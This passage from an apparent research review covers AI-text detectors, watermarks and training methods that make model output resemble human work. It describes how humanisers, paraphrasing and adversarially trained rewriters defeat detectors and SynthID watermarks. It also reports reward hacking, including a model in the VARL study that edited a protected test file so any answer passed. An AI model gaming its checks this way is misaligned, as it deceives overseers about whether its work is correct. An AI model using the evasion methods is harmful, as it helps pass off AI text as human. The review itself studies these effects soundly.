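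The human groups in the experiment also differ from those in real use, where a school or website would have 50 texts by one person. The test collections contain one text per author, so a group of 50 human comments apparently combines 50 people. Combining people averages out their quirks, so the human groups resemble each other more and are easier to tell from AI. Someone whose natural style is close to the AI's would still look suspicious however many texts they supplied, as in the earlier example where half of all writers matched the AI's rate.

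Rivera Soto and colleagues nevertheless argue that pooling is practical, because the people who need to detect AI text often have many samples from the same source. Teachers keep students' earlier essays, conference organisers hold several reviews by the same reviewer, and websites store users' posts. Pooling works best for a source that always uses AI, such as an automated account. If a student uses AI for one essay in ten, the other nine pull the average towards the human level.

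### A detector company's test of its own product

*DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) tested whether retraining protects an AI detector against tools that paraphrase AI text or "humanise" it to evade detection. All three researchers worked for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detectors. They studied 19 of these online tools and trained two versions of a detector, one without any humanised text and one with a small amount from the better tools.

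They humanised both human and AI texts for the second version and kept the original labels. A humanised student essay was still labelled human, so the detector had to learn to ignore the marks that humanising tools leave and look for evidence that AI wrote the original text. The table shows results on student essays.

| Detector | Humanised AI essays caught at a 5% false positive rate | Humanised AI essays caught at the usual threshold | Human essays wrongly flagged at the usual threshold |
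|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 28% | 30% | 5.4% |
| GPTZero | 60% | 35% | 1.5% |
| Pangram Labs, without humanised training text | 96% | 73% | 0.3% |
| Pangram Labs, with humanised training text | 98% | 97% | 3.4% |

At the usual threshold, the added training text raised the share of humanised text caught from 73% to 97%, but it also raised the share of human essays wrongly flagged more than twelvefold. At the same false positive rate, the improvement was only about 2.5 percentage points. Most of the gain at the usual threshold therefore came from the detector flagging more text of both kinds. The first version was already good at giving humanised text higher scores than human text.

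Masrour and colleagues then tried to evade the second version of the detector. They collected humanised essays that it had missed, paired each with the AI essay it came from, and trained GPT-4o to rewrite AI essays in the same way. The detector still caught 93.2% of the resulting essays at its usual threshold and 100% at a 5% false positive rate. The researchers suggest that the underlying language model leaves patterns that further training can't remove.

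Their experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. GPT-4o learned from a fixed set of past successes, and the detector never scored its own attempts. The models trained by Nicks and colleagues, or by David and Gervais, had a more direct signal. The essays that GPT-4o imitated also came from tools whose output was already in the detector's training data. The attack harmed the writing, since a GPT-4o judge preferred the altered version only 14% of the time. The experiment shows that copying earlier evasions isn't enough to beat this detector, but a determined trainer could do more than copy them.

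### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Outside researchers mostly confirm that the leading detectors are accurate on undisguised text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and on texts from recent models, and neither detector made an error. With only 200 human texts, either detector's actual false positive rate could still plausibly be about 1.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found low false positive rates for both companies' "AI" labels, but couldn't measure how many AI essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI.

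Detectors differ more when few false positives are allowed. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2025 study by Jabarian and Imas in which only one of four detectors remained useful when the false positive rate was capped at 0.5%.

Detectors that catch AI text can miss it after it has been disguised. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 published abstracts and had Gemini 3 Flash either edit each one or write a new one from the article. Pangram 3.2 missed fewer than 3% of the new abstracts, and neither it nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015. When the researchers passed the AI versions through one commercial humaniser, both detectors missed at least 96% of them.

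This conflicts with the robustness that Masrour and colleagues reported. The difference in dates may explain part of the conflict, because the humaniser is a later version of a product that they placed in their lowest tier for writing quality in 2025. Retraining a detector on one year's tools evidently doesn't guarantee that it will withstand the next year's. The two studies also used different kinds of writing and different versions of Pangram's detector.

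Karr and colleagues didn't retrain a detector on the humanised abstracts, so the signature may have survived in another form. The humanising tool lengthened the texts from an average of 180 words to 229 and reduced the share of long words from 18.4% to 13.8%. The miss rates after humanising also depend on a single threshold of 0.5. Pangram's average score for the humanised versions of the 2023–2025 abstracts was far lower, at 0.03 to 0.04, but scores below the threshold might still separate AI from human text, as with some of the rewrites David and Gervais tested. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the humanised abstracts kept their scientific meaning.

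Detector companies can respond by collecting such text and training on it. *DACTYL* (2025) reports that Pangram does this regularly and that Pangram's detector did considerably better than other ready-made detectors on an independent test set. The paper compares this work to catching social media bots, where each side has been adapting to the other since about 2010, and on this view a detector needs to work only until its next update.

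### Retrained detectors and unfamiliar writing

The 2026 ELOQUENT contest, in which SHADE took part, provides evidence about how well such updates work. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) started from the previous year's winning method, which changed text after generation and didn't train a language model. A detector trained on the 2025 contest data classified 99% of the resulting Claude Opus 4.7 texts as human. A new detector, whose training data included texts from the 2025 methods, classified only 2.5% as human.

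Retraining the detector may have had a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. The paper's published differences imply that the new detector missed between half and three-quarters of the models' ordinary, undisguised texts. The paper's figures for undisguised text are inconsistent, though, so this may be a reporting error.

The researchers next asked Claude for writing unlike anything in the detector's training data, such as prose in the style of the early twentieth century. As a possible remedy, they also added about 1,000 passages from old books to the human training texts. The table shows the share of Claude's texts that each detector classified as human.

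| Kind of AI text | Average for three detectors trained only on 2025 contest data | Retrained detector | Retrained detector with old books added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified "caveman" English | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation of Borges | 37% | 3% | 10% |
| Early twentieth-century style | 5% | 64% | 66% |
| The same style, modelled on a sample paragraph | 19% | 80% | 85% |
| Stream-of-consciousness story | 98% | – | 65% |

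The retrained detector caught some text that the older ones missed, but it missed most of the text in an early twentieth-century style, nearly all of which the older detectors caught. Only the stream-of-consciousness stories usually got past both the older detectors and the retrained one.

Galat and Rizoiu had predicted that adding old books to the detector's training data would cut the pass rate for text modelled on a sample paragraph from 80% to 20% or less, but it rose to 85%. This is probably because they added old prose only as examples of human writing. The detector could learn that old-fashioned writing is human, but it had no AI imitations from which to learn the difference. Training on both would be a fairer test of whether a signature remains, and the researchers released their detectors and prompts so that others could try it. Their results also come from only 20 topics.

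For each topic, Claude imitated five human texts from the detector's training data. It matched their voice, but at most 0.6% of its texts passed the retrained detectors. This agrees with Rivera Soto and colleagues' finding that a model's style remains detectable when it is asked to imitate someone. Their own rewriting model succeeded after extensive training on human authors, which changed the model itself.

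In the official contest, where a lower score is better, Galat and Rizoiu's team took the first five places.

| Place | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly stream-of-consciousness stories | 0.144 |
| 3 | Named after the 2025 winning method | 0.197 |
| 6 | SHADE, fully trained | 0.320 |
| 7 | SHADE, lighter training | 0.338 |
| 9 | Named after the method that uses a sample paragraph | 0.499 |
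| 10 | A "direct" entry from another team | 0.926 |

If the names are accurate, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the detectors. The 2025 method came third, although the team's own retrained detector caught nearly all text made with it. The method that had done best against that detector in the team's early tests came ninth. Some of the contest's detectors had evidently not learned to recognize the previous year's methods, even though texts made with them had been available for training.

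The companion contest for detectors used equally unfamiliar material. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), the organisers told language models to imitate specific human authors and added surprises such as new models and unknown disguises. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, reports that the same detector's AUROC fell from 0.979 on the 2025 test texts to 0.891 on the 2026 texts, which is still well above chance.

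A related task shows how such losses arise. Condrey trained a detector only on mathematics problems to tell human from AI solutions, then tested it mostly on business, finance and programming. One of its clues was a "Final Answer" heading typical of the model DeepSeek-R1. The heading appeared in 93.6% of the training texts but in none of the test texts, where the clue was therefore useless. Condrey replaced clues of this kind with general measures of vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once. These measures raised the detector's F1 score by 0.172 on familiar material but by only 0.009 on the new subjects.

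A different kind of detector helped much more. Condrey asked two Claude models to judge each solution and used the trained detector only when they disagreed, which raised the F1 score from 0.69 to 0.85. Not every language model can judge text reliably. In tests by Rivera Soto and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen3-14B did no better than guessing on Reddit comments, even when the AI comments were ordinary ones.

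### Deliberate watermarks

A developer can watermark a model's output by having the software slightly favour certain words, chosen with a secret key, as the model writes. A reader with the key can detect the watermark by counting how often those words appear. Without the key or access to a detector that uses it, a trainer has no score to optimise, so the methods that defeat ordinary detectors can't be applied.

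Paraphrasing can remove a watermark without using a detector's score, because the paraphraser chooses new words without the watermark's key. Masrour and colleagues tested this on 1,000 texts that carried Google's SynthID watermark. At a 1% false positive rate, the watermark detector caught 66.5% of the texts before automatic paraphrasing and 1.5% after it. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that the same paraphrasing model, DIPPER, lowered StyleDetect's AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.89. The two tests used different texts and measures, but they suggest that an unintended writing style can remain more detectable after paraphrasing than a deliberate watermark.

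A watermark also has to be added during generation, and anyone who runs an open model can leave it out. A company can instead store everything its model writes and check whether a suspicious text resembles a stored one. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2023 experiment by Krishna and colleagues in which a search through 15 million stored texts caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate. This method doesn't require the model to have a signature, but it works only for text from a company that keeps such records and lets others search them.

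## Experiments that reward language models for resembling human work

Developers also train on the difference between AI and human work to improve output, whether or not anyone can tell that an AI produced it. Two-line bug fixes, stories without stock phrases and brief chatbot answers are all closer to what people produce. The training methods are much the same as those for evading detectors, but it matters less here if training replaces one detectable habit with another, as long as the new habit doesn't make the work worse.

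### Suppressing over-used phrases

The simplest target is a list of phrases. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had models write 2,000 stories each and compared how often words and short phrases appeared in the stories and in human writing. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do, and phrases in which a heart hammers against ribs about 1,200 times as often. Models overuse many of the same words and phrases. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models examined.

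One of their tools needs no training. When a banned phrase appears, the software goes back to where the phrase began, makes its first token less probable and lets the model continue. This removed every banned phrase but slowed generation by 69% to 96%, so Paech and colleagues also trained the model to avoid the phrases. Their method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), acts only where a banned phrase would begin. It raises the scores of several alternative tokens above that of the rejected one, stops once they lead by a set margin, and keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their starting values.

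The table shows results for Gemma with lists of 2,000 to 8,000 banned patterns. GPT-5 rated the writing out of 100.

| Training | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Vocabulary diversity (original model = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 83–92% | 67.3–68.9 | 95–101 |
| DPO | 81–82% | 54.6–63.0 | 74–91 |

The stopping point seems essential. When the researchers set the margin so high that it never took effect, quality fell to 19.6 and the model ended up repeating single words.

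FTPO stops when the alternatives become more likely than the listed phrase, a point that has no fixed relation to how often people use the phrase. If training cut every listed phrase by 90%, one that the model used 1,200 times as often as people do would still be 120 times too common, while one that it used six times as often would become rarer than in human writing. Some models use constructions like "it's not X, it's Y" about six times as often as people. The software reduced these to zero in one small model, which is below the human rate.

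After one set of over-used phrases is banned, others can also emerge, so the tool's published settings include a second search. Even so, the trained Gemma's list of over-used phrases was closer to those of human authors than any other tested model's. Paech and colleagues left the effect on AI-text detectors to future work.

### A fixed score for human-like conversation

A list of phrases captures little of how a person holds a conversation. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) looked for broader traits in transcripts of a Turing test, in which each judge chatted with a person and a language model and guessed which was which. The human judges were right in only 55% of the 557 games the researchers kept. GPT-5 read the same pairs of conversations, was right in 65% of them, and gave reasons for each choice.

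Hasan and colleagues condensed its 2,735 reasons into 32 traits. GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, and a logistic regression found the weights that best separated people from AI. The 16 traits with the largest weights were enough to classify 77% of conversations correctly. They give the score

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ + b

where a is the rating for a trait, w is its weight and b is a constant. Some of the weights are surprising:

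| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | +1.37 |
| Small typos and informal punctuation | +0.71 |
| Lowercase texting style | +0.47 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Niche cultural references from personal memory | −0.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

GPT-5 had proposed all of these as signs of a person, but in this data the last three predicted AI authorship after controlling for the other traits. A model trained on the score therefore gains 2.7 points by becoming two steps briefer and another 1.5 by becoming two steps less idiomatic. The score is also linear, so, as with the fixed detector in the earlier example, a model can keep gaining points after it passes the human average.

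The score carried over to other conversations. On 146 doctor-patient dialogues, it separated human patients from AI ones with an AUROC of 0.91, although the AI was GPT-3.5, an old model by then.

To create training data, Hasan and colleagues invented 1,800 patients and had eight models produce 12,600 conversations in the patients' voices. They paired higher-scoring conversations with lower-scoring ones about the same patient, then used DPO on these pairs to train seven open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The scores rose but stayed below zero for most models. The human patients in the medical dialogues averaged −1.66, so zero isn't the human level in this setting.

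To test the result, 69 people played a doctor, chatted with two AI patients side by side and rated which seemed more human. The trained version of Qwen2.5 14B had a win rate of 62%, compared with 54% for the original and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates include matches against GPT-4o-mini. At most 108 of the 326 comparisons were between the trained and original models, and the overall ratings imply that the trained one would win about 55% of those, a modest gain. No participant compared either model with a real person.

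Participants also explained how they had decided, and 22 of the 55 answers mentioned brevity, the trait with the largest weight. Another 18 mentioned recognisable AI markers such as dashes. These markers aren't among the 16 traits, so the score didn't reward models for dropping them.

The trained model's conversations became more alike in how brief they were, how often the model asked follow-up questions, how well it stayed on topic, and how directly it answered questions about itself. Its use of slang and its references to recent events became more varied. Hasan and colleagues consider these observations inconclusive, but one would expect a linear score to cause narrowing, which resembles mild mode collapse.

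### A general model as the judge

A developer could ask a capable language model whether a reply sounds human instead of using a list of traits. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Echo-N1* while building a companion chatbot. They ran into reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's messages became strange. The general models they tried as judges were already poor at telling human messages from AI ones, so a higher score was little evidence that a message was more human.

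The Turing-test results suggest that GPT-5 had trouble partly because it weighed the evidence poorly. It was right 65% of the time when it chose between two conversations, but a regression that weighted its own trait ratings classified single conversations with 77% accuracy. General models have since improved. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon could classify whole texts almost perfectly in late 2026, although a single chat message contains much less evidence.

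Zhang and colleagues responded by training their own judge on labelled human and AI messages. The judge writes out its reasoning and then labels each message as human or machine, and the chatbot gets a reward of 1 for "human" and 0 for "machine". A judge trained on messages without their context learned mostly about style, so the chatbot could get the reward with replies that sounded human but didn't fit the conversation.

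The researchers therefore added two kinds of example that a judge can't classify from style alone, because classifying them requires context. In one, an AI reply replaced the last human reply in a real conversation. In the other, they swapped the final user messages of two conversations, so that a well-written reply no longer answered what came before it. The chatbot's full reward also included a separate score for empathy, so its overall improvement can't be credited to human-likeness training alone.

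### Rubrics learned from expert writing

A further problem with using AI judges to improve writing is that they often prefer AI prose. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed one section from published computer science papers and had models write a replacement. As judges, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the AI version to the published one in 64% to 85% of comparisons. With a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, the AI version won every time. Such a rubric would detect AI text very well if the version it favored were labeled as AI, but using it as a reward would make AI writing less like human writing.

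Li and colleagues instead learned their rubrics from the difference between expert and AI writing. A prompt tells one language model how to write scoring criteria for a given paper. A second model repeatedly revises that prompt so that the resulting criteria score expert writing further above AI writing. On papers not used in this process, the AI sections initially scored 4.2 points above the human ones, but after the revisions they scored as much as 2.8 points below. The early criteria had rewarded sections that summarized the whole paper, while the later ones rewarded authors for including only what belonged in the section.

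Li and colleagues tested whether the criteria tracked quality or only detected AI quirks by scoring human papers of different standards against GPT-5.6. The best papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and weak ones by 0.37, so the criteria appear to measure something about good writing.

They then trained Qwen3.5 27B on the rubrics with reinforcement learning, learned new rubrics from the differences between the trained model's writing and the experts', and trained the model again on both sets. They used a third set of rubrics only for testing. The scores below are scaled so that the human sections average 10.

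| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

The middle column shows displacement unusually clearly. By the second rubrics, the original model scored slightly above the human level. Training on the first rubrics lowered its score to 7.0, so the training largely caused the weakness measured by the second rubrics. Another round of training corrected it. By the third rubrics, the model then fell only slightly short of the human level, although similar averages don't rule out other differences between the two sets of texts. The first column shows the overshooting expected when training against a fixed score.

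In a small blind test on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's section to the original model's in 16 of 18 cases. They preferred its story continuations in 19 of 20. Neither test compared the trained model's writing with the human text.

The stories also changed in ways the rubrics didn't measure. Li and colleagues trained a story model on one set of rubrics, raising its score from 2.8 to 8.2, and then counted simple features of the text. They also trained a version with an added reward, computed by a short program, for matching the paired human text on such features.

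| Feature | Human | Before training | Rubrics only | Rubrics and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

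When the model was trained with rubrics alone, its sentences went from too short to far too long, and its semicolons from too few to too many. The program corrected most of this without lowering the rubric score. It didn't restore the variety of vocabulary, which had matched human writing before training, and questions and exclamations stayed rare. A detector that counted these features could still have distinguished the model's text from human writing to some degree.

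The method also depends on a judge that can apply the criteria. When Li and colleagues trained a model to write sections of Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0. They attribute the small gain at least partly to the training judge. In a separate comparison of judges, a weaker judge scored AI articles and stories above expert ones even when it used the learned rubrics.

### A discriminator combined with a test of correctness

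In that work the rubrics changed only between rounds. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a discriminator throughout, as in a GAN, and combined it with a test of whether the output does its job. Their method is called VARL, for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. The reward for an output y is

(1 if y passes the test, otherwise 0) × D(φ(y))

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced the output. The feature map φ is a rule that decides which part or description of the output the discriminator receives. An output that fails the test earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator therefore trains only on outputs that pass, which stops it from relying on mistakes to recognise the model.

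If the discriminator is optimal, the average reward for passing outputs is

½ − ¼ Σ (p − q)²/(p + q)

where p and q are the human and AI probabilities of each possible value of φ(y). The average is highest, at one half, when the two match. Take the closing sentence about the future from the earlier examples, which 50% of human texts contain. A model that never used it would average 0.33 per correct text, one that used it 60% of the time would average 0.495, and an exact match would average 0.5. Removing the last ten percentage points of difference is thus worth about as much as raising the pass rate from 60% to 60.6%. The reward discourages large departures from human work but does little about small ones.

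Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks and compared it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a passing result.

| Task | Test | What the discriminator receives | Success before | Success with VARL | Problem when only the test counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | The program's unit tests | The problem, the faulty code and the fix | 50% | 65% | Rewrites whole programs |
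| Writing stories | An AI judge prefers the story to a human one | A short description of the story | 2% | 22% | Repeats a narrow style |
| Number puzzles | A test file that the model can alter | The finished code files | 20% | 60% | Changes the test |

The faulty programs came from programming contests, and each was paired with a person's correction. People usually change as little as possible when they fix a program. The model trained only on tests made very large edits even though the prompt asked for small ones, while the model trained with VARL made edits close in size to human ones. In one example, a program was meant to store a sorted list but stored nothing, and it also used the wrong symbol for powers. A model trained only to imitate human fixes corrected the symbol but left the list error in place. The model trained only on tests replaced the program with a new one that was also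 wrong. The model trained with VARL corrected both faults and changed nothing else.

Imitation alone and the discriminator alone each produced small edits but hardly improved accuracy. The size of a human edit is visible in every example, but whether the edit is correct depends on what the program does when it runs, which is much harder to learn from the text.

For stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each attempt with a human story during training, and GPT-5.5 did so in the final evaluation. Rewarding wins alone gave a slightly higher win rate than VARL, but more than half of the stories it produced had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other methods. GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories from each source on 15 features, including genre, pacing and type of ending. On these features, VARL's stories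 varied more than those produced by rewarding wins alone, and their distribution was closer to that of human stories.

The number puzzles ask a model to reach a target, such as 56, by combining numbers such as 2, 29 and 54. The model returns its solution together with a test file that it has been told not to change, and it can cheat by editing the file so that any answer passes. Training on the test alone led the model to cheat in this way. Under VARL, cheating rose around training step 30 and then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of model output, which removed the reward for it.

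The examples to imitate in this task came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and a tenth of them involved cheating. Matching them exactly would have meant cheating about 10% of the time, but VARL's rate was 1%. This is better than the target, but it also means that VARL's output still differed from the examples. If most of the examples had involved cheating, the same discriminator might have encouraged it.

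Multiplying the two parts of the reward gave better results on the puzzles than adding them. When the researchers added them, a cheating answer could still receive the full reward for passing the test. In bug fixing, the choice made little difference.

A KL penalty was a poor substitute for the discriminator. Damani and colleagues first trained models to imitate the examples, then rewarded passing results under three penalty settings, including no penalty. Cheating on the puzzles stayed above 96% in all three. They explain that the penalty compares the models token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse mostly ordinary code. The discriminator scores the whole answer, so it can respond to the one change that makes the answer a cheat.

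### Choosing which differences to train on

A discriminator that receives raw text can use any difference that lowers its loss, and the easiest one to use is often trivial. When Damani and colleagues gave a discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length. The model then changed the length of its stories and the discriminator adapted, so the lengths kept oscillating while the stories won less often. In the GAN example, the rate of closing sentences cycled between extremes for a similar reason.

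The feature map prevented this by replacing each story with a few sentences in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite described its plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. Two stories with the same description get the same score, whatever their length or punctuation. For bug fixes, the map only had to remove the model's written reasoning, which the human examples lacked and which would always have identified a fix as the model's.

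Even if the descriptions of human and AI stories had identical distributions, the stories could still differ in any property that the descriptions omit. The semicolons and long sentences in Li and colleagues' stories show how far such properties can drift when the reward doesn't measure them. Choosing a feature map therefore means deciding in advance which signatures matter and accepting that the others may remain or grow.

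Damani and colleagues updated their discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs fell below 80%, so that it wouldn't get too far ahead of the model. They also mixed old outputs with new ones in its training, so that it could still detect the model's earlier habits. They don't report its final accuracy. Because they managed the discriminator to help train the model, that figure would be a poor estimate of what a detector trained only for accuracy could achieve.

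The story results show indirectly that the trained model's stories were still easy to tell apart from human ones, partly because they were worse. A win rate of 22% means that GPT-5.5 preferred the human story in 78% of pairs. Guessing that the preferred story was the human one would therefore be right 78% of the time, down from 98% before training. The limit that applies to AUROC also applies to this figure, so 78% requires a total variation distance of at least a third.

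### What updating the score changed

The five methods differ in whether the score could respond to the model's new habits.

| Study | Score used in training | Updated as the model changed? | Difference that remained or appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paech and colleagues | List of over-used phrases | Second search before training | Some banned phrases survived |
| Hasan and colleagues | Weighted sum of 16 traits | No | Less variety in four traits |
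| Zhang and colleagues | General model, later a trained judge | No, but replaced after it failed | Strange messages under the first judge |
| Li and colleagues | Learned rubrics | Between rounds | Sentence length and punctuation in stories |
| Damani and colleagues | Discriminator | Throughout | Human stories still preferred in 78% of pairs |

Training on fixed scores pushed the output past human levels or made it less varied, as the theory of fixed detectors predicts. Updating the scoring helped in the two cases where its effect is visible. The second round of rubrics repaired the damage from the first, and updates to the discriminator probably ended the cheating. But the studies used different models and tasks, and none compared a frozen discriminator with an updated one in otherwise identical training.

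Li and colleagues also tried training the rubric writer continuously alongside the story model. The gap between human and AI scores shrank until the rubric writer could no longer tell the two apart. But the AI stories still differed detectably from the human ones. On the fixed rubrics from the earlier experiment, the same story model scored only 6.0, against 10 for the human authors.

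## Comparisons of language models before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually train the model first on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and sometimes also with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. These stages don't normally involve a detector, so comparing the model before and after them can show whether a signature was there from the start or came from tuning.

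### How detectors score base models

Xu and colleagues used the detectors GPTZero and Pangram to compare language models before and after instruction tuning. They took the first sentence of 256 human-written passages, including news reports and scientific abstracts, had each model continue from it, and scored only the continuation. The table gives the average probability of human authorship that each detector assigned to text from Meta's Llama-3-8B.

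| Version of Llama-3-8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gap was similar for another open model, Qwen3-8B. It was also similar when the opening sentences came from AI-written passages, so the gap probably isn't mainly due to a base model partly recalling human-written passages it might have seen in training.

These high scores may reflect the detectors' training more than the text itself. Pangram explains its detector by pointing to traits of assistants, which have to write clear, helpful answers and have preferences from training that are hard to suppress. In a later retest, *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) found that Pangram 4 flagged 10 of 30 texts from the Llama-3-8B base model, but only 1 of 30 from a 32-billion-parameter base model.

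Other detectors have done much better on base models. In experiments by Nicks and colleagues, Originality recognised text from the original Llama 2 base model almost perfectly, although GPTZero performed close to chance. OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier was trained on text from GPT-2, a base model, and *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) notes that it identified similar text with high accuracy.

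### Training that restores the human score

Xu and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned models further on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of ordinary web text, with plain next-word prediction. This restored much of the human score without using a detector in training, possibly by undoing the instruction tuning. The resulting models were useless for rewriting text, and Xu and colleagues cite other work in which such training badly damaged a model's ability to follow instructions. The control shows that a tuned model can lose the signature, but leaves open whether it can do so and remain a good assistant.

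Their rewriting method, which outperformed StealthRL, lightly trains a model to turn AI paraphrases back into the original human passages, then runs a text through it repeatedly. Human scores generally rose with each round, but the meaning drifted. In one book summary, a young woman became "a little girl" as both detectors' human scores went from 0% to 100%. Human text can thus replace a detector's score as the training target. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports a similar effect without rewriting. GPTZero's accuracy fell to chance on social media posts written by fine-tuned models.

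In one variant of the rewriter, Xu and colleagues trained only the base model's output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. With Llama, human scores then rose only with a much sharper loss of meaning, and with Qwen they stayed far below those of the ordinary rewriter. If the signature were just a short list of suspicious words, making those words less likely in the output layer should have been enough. Xu and colleagues infer that the necessary changes lie deeper in the network. This inference is tentative, because training one layer may also be too little to learn the rewriting task properly.

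In the other variant, Xu and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano on the same pairs through the company's fine-tuning interface. Its rewrites kept the original meaning, but their human scores soon fell and stayed low. The method had worked on open models that were already instruction-tuned, so earlier tuning alone doesn't explain the failure. Xu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's system adds further tuning of its own, but they couldn't check this.

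### Grammar and vocabulary

A commercial detector's score doesn't show which properties of the text produced it. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) measured 66 grammatical and rhetorical features directly. They gave models about 500 words from each of several thousand human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared the models' text with what the human author had written next.

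GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "evading Show's heavy blows", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nominalisations, nouns like "development" formed from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 models also overused both, while the base versions stayed closer to human rates. Vocabulary followed the same pattern. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, at 155 times the human rate. The smaller Llama base model overused "Deborah" most, largely because a single text repeated it 308 times. Base models are prone to this kind of repetition, which differs from an assistant's consistent overuse of certain words across texts.

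The 70-billion-parameter Llama models departed from human style in much the same ways as the 8-billion-parameter ones, which counts against Sadasivan and colleagues' assumption that more advanced models come closer to human text. Only the Llama models isolate the effect of tuning, though, because OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o. Some of the differences also come from the task. For example, the tuned Llama models overused "continuation" partly because they sometimes announced that a continuation would follow.

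*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found that a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest overall to human English. How closely a model matched human English also depended on the sampling temperature. In text-completion mode, GPT-3.5 did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable word.

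A text can have human-like rates of individual features and still be distinguishable from human writing. Reinhart and colleagues trained random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, to separate human text from one model's text at a time, and these were typically right 93% to 98% of the time. A simpler classifier that only adds up the features did about as well on the tuned models but was right only about 75% of the time on the Llama base models. The base models therefore seem to differ from humans partly in how they combine features. Even 75% is well above chance. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, it requires a total variation distance of at least 0.5 between the two distributions.

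A detector trained on text from base models can evidently miss text from tuned ones. When Reinhart and colleagues tested their random forests on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, those trained on tuned models did better than chance, while those trained on base models were right exactly half the time.

### How tuning narrows what a model writes

Tuning can also create a signature by reducing variety, much as mode collapse does in GANs. Suppose people's answers to a question fall evenly into seven kinds, and a model's fall evenly into three of them. The total variation distance is 4/7, or about 0.57. A detector limited to 1% false positives would still catch only 2.3% of the model's answers, because people give those answers too. A reader with many answers from the same model would soon notice that four kinds were missing.

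*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this narrowing in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage of tuning. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity as 100%.

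| Version | Training on example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct versions went through the same kinds of training but lost diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. Think's example answers came from only two other AI models, while Instruct's came from a wider range. Instruct's training started from the Think version after it had lost diversity, and the broader examples restored a median of 40% of that loss. The order of training may also have contributed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data.

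RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and kept nearly all its diversity, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's, while those by Think and Instruct won more than 97%. Some of the narrowing in the other models reflects fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss in diversity remained on a set of programming problems. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of that loss was a narrowing among correct answers.

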